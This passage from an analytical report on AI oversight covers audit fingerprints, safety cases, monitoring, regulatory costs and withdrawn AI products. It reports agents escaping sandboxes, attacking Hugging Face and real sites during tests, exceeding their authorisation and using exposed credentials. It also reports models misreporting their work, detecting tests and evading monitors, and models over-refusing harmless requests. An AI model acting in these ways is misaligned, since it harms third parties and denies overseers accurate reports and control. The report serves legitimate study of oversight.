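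An ID shows which job was running, but an outsider also needs to know whether the model in use is the one the auditor tested. A cryptographic fingerprint can help. This is a short code that anyone can calculate from a file, and changing even one character of the file changes the code completely. The common SHA-256 method has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible codes, so in practice nobody can find two files with the same code.

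Here is how it could work for the hiring tool:

1. The vendor calculates the fingerprint of everything that affects a score, including the model, the surrounding code and the settings, and publishes it with the date.
2. The auditor gets a copy, checks that its fingerprint matches, tests it, and puts the fingerprint in the audit report.
3. The vendor logs every later application with its score and the fingerprint of the tool in use.
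4. The auditor picks logged applications at random, runs them through the tested copy and compares the scores.

Without the last step, the vendor could write the audited fingerprint in the log while using a different tool. If the vendor secretly used another tool for 1% of applications, 300 random checks would catch at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

This assumes that the two tools give different scores and that the vendor can't predict which applications the auditor will pick.

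Rerunning a chatbot is harder because its wording is partly random. The log needs to include the random numbers used, and even then, small rounding differences between chips can change an answer. Developers have two other ways to tie an output to a fingerprint.

One is secure hardware, in which a chip calculates the fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs that fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. Apple has used this approach since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for an iPhone. According to Apple, the phone sends a request only to servers whose signed fingerprint appears in a public list. Apple did this to protect privacy, but it shows that the technique can work in a mass-market product.

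*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that runs a whole audit inside secure hardware, using Meta's openly available Llama 3.1. The auditor doesn't see the model and the developer doesn't see the test questions, which would help prevent model theft and test leaks. But anyone relying on the result has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly broken into secure hardware, sometimes by physically tampering with the machine. Tampering is a greater concern than usual in an audit because the developer being audited may own the machine.

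The other way is a zero-knowledge proof that a particular model produced a particular output, which doesn't require trust in a chip. Generating the proof is still very slow. For a model with 13 billion parameters, much smaller than frontier models, *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports taking up to 15 minutes to prove one run that normally takes about a second.

If anyone can download a model, outsiders can check a company's service without any of this, by comparing its answers with those from their own copy. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models this way and found that 11 gave a different pattern of answers from the version Meta had released. Some of the companies may have compressed the model to save money. Whatever the reason, a safety test of Meta's version might not have applied to what the customers of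 those 11 services were using.

### What a match proves

If all the checks succeed, they prove that the auditor and the public got the same system, but not that the auditor's test was any good. A hiring tool that misses 24% of qualified people with career breaks will still miss 24% when its fingerprint matches. If the auditor never tested career breaks, the match may make people more confident in the tool than they should be, and the checks could become a technically impressive form of audit washing.

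The fingerprint also covers only what the vendor put into it. If it leaves out the filter that blocks harmful requests, the vendor can switch off the filter without changing the fingerprint. But correcting a spelling mistake in a help message could change the fingerprint, and the fingerprint doesn't show whether a change was trivial or dangerous. A vendor that updates its tool every day would need someone to decide which updates require another audit.

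Once a retest has shown that a repair works, the auditor can check later outputs against the new fingerprint to see whether customers are getting the repaired version.

### Safety cases

Logs and fingerprints supply evidence, but someone still has to explain why that evidence shows a system is safe. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024) recommends doing this with a safety case, a method from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a report that argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. "Safe enough" means that the system poses no unacceptable risk, and deciding which risks are acceptable is the kind of value judgement that Laux and colleagues worried about leaving to developers.

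*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a model won't cause a catastrophe. A developer can argue that the model isn't capable of causing one, that the controls around it would prevent one, that the model wouldn't try even if it could, or that trustworthy AI advisers have judged it safe. As models become more capable, the first argument gets harder to make, and developers have to rely more on the others.

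A written argument lets a reviewer look for a weak step. Suppose a developer claims that an agent would escape its sandbox (the isolated environment it runs in) in 1 of 100 attempts, and that the monitor would miss 1 escape in 10. If these failures are independent, an agent would escape unnoticed once in 1,000 attempts. But an agent capable of escaping may also be good at hiding. If the monitor misses half of the escapes, the rate is 1 in 200. A reviewer who saw only a statement that the risk was low couldn't tell that it depended on the failures being independent.

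On 28 September 2026, two months after tracing the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as in aviation will be difficult. The guidelines cover training but not the use of the finished model.

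卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI should review a training run. A colleague from outside the training team writes a "dissent report" that looks for weaknesses in the argument for the run, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to verify the argument. If a new security flaw undermines it, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run.

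The dissent report fits Lerner and Tetlock's findings on when accountability improves judgment, but the critic and the senior leaders work for the same company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company now uses safety cases, and that an internal advisory group may review its decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI's outside assessors come closer to an independent check. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo will test four claims, including that training didn't reward models for subverting safeguards and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion. If Apollo found one of these claims false, any safety case that relied on it would need rewriting.

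### Has any of this made a system more reliable?

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its new monitoring on past incidents. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. In a separate test on a small set of earlier incidents, OpenAI says the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before and missed only minor cases.

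These before-and-after comparisons on the same events are stronger evidence than most of the proposals can offer. But OpenAI ran them itself and knew what had happened in each incident when it designed the safeguards. A recording also can't show how the agents would have behaved if someone had tried to stop them, or how often the monitor raises false alarms. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent results for Control Room and no count of the times the system has stopped a job.

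A more realistic test came in September, when a model in training got onto the live internet through a misconfigured network setting. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The 35 seconds that Control Room takes would have added only about 3% to those 18 minutes, so OpenAI would gain more from faster detection than from its plan to cut the 35 seconds to zero.

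If OpenAI's figures are right, it has become better at noticing when its models misbehave. This improvement in oversight could prevent real harm, but it doesn't mean the models misbehave less often. There is less evidence for the other designs. Apple's servers work at scale but weren't built to reduce errors, while the hardware audits and zero-knowledge proofs are prototypes whose builders measured whether they ran and how fast. Nobody seems to have compared the error rates of similar AI systems with and without these features.

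### Choices hidden in the design

In *Saving governance-by-design*, the law professors Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger (2018) use the term more broadly, for any deliberate use of technology to embed values. They object that this can hide political choices from the public. A legislature has to debate a change to a rule, but when engineers build the rule into a product, it soon looks like just the way the product works. They also think designers tend to pursue one value at the expense of others, and that regulators often lack the expertise to notice.

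After the disputed US election of 2000, Congress paid states to replace their old voting equipment, and many bought touchscreen machines that kept no paper record. The machines were easier for some disabled people to use, but they left election officials with no independent record to recount, and few voters knew about this tradeoff.

The tools described here involve similar choices. A log of every conversation helps an auditor reconstruct what a chatbot did, but it also stores people's medical worries and private arguments, which someone could steal or subpoena. An engineer who chooses whether to delete the log after 30 days or five years is also deciding how much privacy to give up for accountability.

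Mulligan and Bamberger would keep governance by design. They recommend making designs modest and easy to change later, giving priority to human and public rights, ensuring that regulators have enough authority and technical skill, and deciding publicly what to build in. These principles are sensible, but they don't specify how long to keep the log.

InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities and wants developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. OpenAI says society should decide how far AI may go, but it also suggests basing the limits largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations.

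The choice of metric affects which models the limits would catch. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much more capable without getting any closer to a limit based on perplexity alone. OpenAI has published its own models' perplexity over time, but outsiders can't verify the figures because OpenAI calculated them with internal code.

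## When does oversight restrict a system instead of improving it?

Limits like the ones OpenAI proposed would hold developers back until their safeguards caught up, but wouldn't make any model better by themselves. Critics say that most oversight of AI works this way. Audits take money that could have gone into engineering, and when a useful product arrives a year late, people go without it for that year. The US government has largely taken the critics' side. Verma and colleagues describe an executive order of January 2025 that revoked AI policies the new administration saw as barriers to innovation. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the venture capitalist David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, argues that AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves. Others warn that restrictions would let China overtake the United States.

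Supporters of oversight reply that nobody can sensibly rely on a product until someone has found where it fails, so checking is part of making it, as crash tests are part of making cars. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants slower development and outside evaluation, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has endorsed the idea.

Both sides of the debate over AI oversight have a financial interest in it. Jensen Huang, who calls warnings of human extinction "doomsday narratives", runs Nvidia, which sells most AI chips. Anthropic and OpenAI could afford to comply with rules that would ruin a smaller competitor.

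### Higher accuracy from fewer cases

Like the hypothetical hiring tool barred from judging applicants with career breaks, a service can become more reliable without any change to its model. Suppose an app identifies skin conditions from photographs. It is right 95% of the time for adults, who make up 80% of its patients, and 60% of the time for children, who make up the rest. Its overall accuracy is

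(0.8 × 95%) + (0.2 × 60%) = 88%.

If a regulator bars the app from diagnosing children, its accuracy rises to 95%. Out of 1,000 patients, the number who get a wrong answer falls from 120 to 40. This is a gain for anyone deciding whether to believe the app.

After the ban, the 200 children need another source of advice, though the app would have been right about 120 of them. If they all see a doctor who is right 80% of the time, 160 get a correct diagnosis and accuracy across all 1,000 patients rises to 92%. If they can only see a nurse who is right half the time, overall accuracy falls below its level before the ban, to 86%.

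Some of the children may get no diagnosis at all. For them, the ban takes away three right answers for every two wrong ones it prevents, so it helps only if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good. That could easily be true of a missed cancer, but probably isn't true of a mild rash.

Developers can also have a system decline the cases it is unsure about. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2021) tested this on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy on the remaining cases rose, but the gaps between groups often widened, and for some groups accuracy fell as the system declined more cases. So a developer that advertises 95% accuracy should also publish how many people the system turns away and which groups they belong to.

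### Three systems that companies withdrew or held back

Twitter largely dropped its image-cropping tool in 2021. The software predicted which part of a photograph people would look at first and showed only that part in the timeline. In September 2020, users posted examples in which it seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. Twitter's own researchers then tested it on pairs of faces and found a 4% departure from equal treatment in favour of white people and an 8% departure in favour of women. Instead of retraining the model, Twitter began showing most photographs in full, reasoning that people should decide how to crop their own pictures.

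People outside Twitter complained about its photo-cropping model, but Twitter itself measured the bias and decided to mostly stop using the model. The model didn't improve, which hardly mattered because a timeline works well with uncropped photographs. People learned more about the model after that, when Twitter ran a contest for outsiders to find more bias in it. The winner showed that it also favoured faces that looked slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned.

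Outside pressure played a larger part in IBM's exit from general-purpose face recognition in June 2020. The Gender Shades audit had exposed the product's errors, and campaigners and politicians had cited the results. But IBM left during the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, not after a new test, and its stated concerns included mass surveillance and racial profiling. A more accurate product wouldn't have addressed those concerns, and could have made surveillance more effective.

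IBM shut down a face recognition product it had already improved. IBM's software could then no longer misidentify anyone, but police forces could still buy face recognition from other vendors. Amazon and Microsoft kept their products but restricted sales to the police, Amazon initially for a year and Microsoft pending a US law on the technology. Nobody seems to have measured whether police forces went without face recognition or switched to more or less accurate software, so it isn't clear whether these decisions reduced misidentifications.

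OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra after an internal check. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

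The shelved model was also better at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and avoiding "laziness", where it gives up when it meets an obstacle. No outside body ordered OpenAI to hold the model back, but outside pressure may have contributed, since OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

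The delay was fairly short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, on 17 November. Since OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 in October, customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for an upgrade.

It is less clear that they got a more reliable model as a result. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people want. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, which resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. The new model also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested and was better at evading monitoring in some tests.

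These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, not the shelved GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still be much better than GPT-6.1. Shelving GPT-6.1 protected customers from a model that OpenAI considered worse than the one they already had. But GPT-6.2 doesn't seem to report more honestly than the model they already had either.

### The price of caution

Safeguards restrict a system most directly when they make it refuse harmless requests. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues measured this in *XSTest* (2023) with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer program. Meta's Llama 2 refused more than a third of them.

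Better engineering can reduce the drawbacks of oversight. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which government testers later attacked, are the best-documented example. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report in *Constitutional Classifiers* that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 artificial attacks from 86% to 4.4%. The classifiers also raised refusals in a sample of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance, and used 23.7% more computing power. If that increase in refusals were real, a service with 10 million conversations a day would refuse 38,000 more of them. Most users would not notice, but they might pay more to cover the extra computing.

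OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, refusals rose from 59% to 91.5%. That figure doesn't measure how often the model refuses to help people defend their own networks. OpenAI planned to offer a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cybersecurity refusals only to a small group that it had separately approved. Security staff outside that group get the same underlying model but less help from it.

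Most figures for the cost of complying with AI rules are forecasts. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, and that verification could cost another €3,000 to €7,500, for a total of 5% to 9% of the system's price. But a study for the Commission estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000. At the top of that range, the cost would be about 0.2% of sales for a company that sells 1,000 systems, but nearly all the sales of a company that sells two. Rules with high fixed costs can therefore drive out small developers whose products are just as good.

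Delay can also do harm, depending on how the checks work. Ariel Dora Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of high-risk medical device to the US regulator waited about seven months (34%) longer for approval than the next company did. The novelty of the technology explained little of this. Approval got faster once the regulator had published guidelines for that kind of device, so much of the delay seems to have come from uncertainty about what evidence was enough. AI auditors have the same difficulty because they still lack agreed standards.

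An outside test of a frontier model can be much quicker. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a review that took less than three weeks, from 26 October to 13 November, and ended four days before the launch. SecureBio tested an early version with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, and found that the model itself rarely refused requests to help evade biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. Versions with all their safeguards on had refused throughout, so the change improved the model's backup protection in case the filters failed. SecureBio's account doesn't show how many harmless biology questions the updated version refuses.

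There is little evidence yet on whether AI rules drive companies out of business, and the closest comes from privacy law. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They estimate that the EU's data protection law led about a third of existing apps to disappear and halved the number of new apps. If that is right, the law kept many products from people who would have liked them, including some that were never released.

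This is a warning about rules that apply to millions of small developers, but it doesn't transfer easily to audits of AI. Data protection law restricts what data apps may collect, and some of the apps that vanished may have depended on collecting too much. The law also affected apps everywhere at about the same time, so there was no good comparison group. A rule that covers only the handful of companies building frontier models couldn't cause such a mass exit, although it could discourage a new company from joining them.

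### When the test does the damage

Testing can also hurt people who have nothing to do with the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed further incidents in tests run by two outside organisations, AISI and the security company Irregular.

AISI told AI agents to attack a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. It gave them internet access so that they could work as a real attacker would, and switched off the safeguards against cyberattacks to measure the models' underlying ability. In 19 cases, agents went beyond the simulation. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which opened accounts with real companies and used a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed. AISI hadn't told the agents what they could and couldn't do on the internet, and thinks this may have contributed.

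Irregular's test was supposed to have no internet connection, but someone had configured it wrongly, and the fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model broke into the real site, apparently thinking it was part of the exercise. It had followed its instructions, so a better-behaved model might have done the same. The test harmed the website's owner, though only other people could benefit from it.

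AISI spotted the activity three days after the evaluation began and contained it within about an hour. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, Anthropic started looking for its own incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure, about five months after the earliest one. Its first search found three incidents, or one for every 47,000 test runs. The article points out that the number of known incidents depends on who looks for them, and few other developers have published how many runs they checked.

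These accidents are a reason to isolate tests better, but isolation may also make tests less informative, since testers can't see what an agent would do with internet access if it has none. After the incidents, OpenAI said it would review how it assesses testers' requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. That is sensible, but it could also give the company more control over what outsiders can find.

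### Do strict rules lead to better products?

Some defenders of regulation go further and say good rules can improve products enough to pay for themselves. The business scholar Michael Porter made this argument about pollution in 1991, and economists call it the Porter hypothesis. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), he and Claas van der Linde argued that pollution is often a sign of waste, so a company that has to reduce it may discover a cheaper way of working. For example, the electronics company Raytheon had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Its scientists first thought this was impossible, but they found a reusable cleaner that lowered costs and improved the boards.

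One objection is that companies like saving money and shouldn't need a law to make them do it. Porter and van der Linde answered that managers have limited time and information, so they miss opportunities until something makes them look. That is plausible for some companies, but it doesn't show how often the savings exceed the costs. In the same journal issue, Palmer, Oates and Portney replied that anyone can collect success stories, and that the savings were small compared with what American companies spent on pollution control.

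Later research supports a weaker claim, that regulation can push companies to innovate but usually still costs them money overall. Lanoie, Laurent-Lucchetti and colleagues (2011), in *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance*, used a survey of about 4,200 facilities in seven countries. Facilities that faced stricter environmental policy did more research on reducing their environmental impact. This research helped their business, but not enough to offset the direct cost of the rules.

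Something similar has happened with AI, though not always because of a rule. The face-analysis companies had better products to sell after Gender Shades. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorisation when given a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and OpenAI reports 0% for GPT-6 Astra. Companies will pay more for an agent they can leave alone with a task, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to fix this behaviour.

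But OpenAI designed and ran that test. Six days after the launch, it added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. Less than three weeks later, it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model had exceeded its authority, so the improvement hadn't carried over reliably to the next version.

The Porter hypothesis also fits some AI faults much better than others. Wasted chemicals cost a factory money, so reducing waste can pay for itself. But when a hiring tool rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant bears most of the loss, and the employer may never learn of the mistake. A developer is less likely to recover the cost of fixing such errors, and fewer customers will ask for the fix.

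Porter and van der Linde wanted rules that set a clear goal, leave the method to the company and avoid uncertainty about what will come next. New York's hiring law does almost the reverse by prescribing a calculation without setting a goal for the result. A limit on how many qualified applicants a tool may wrongly reject would be closer to their idea, and the vendor could decide whether to collect better data, retrain the model or ask applicants different questions. Even then, a vendor could meet the limit most cheaply by withdrawing the tool from the jobs where it performs worst, unless the rule also counted the applicants the tool no longer screened.
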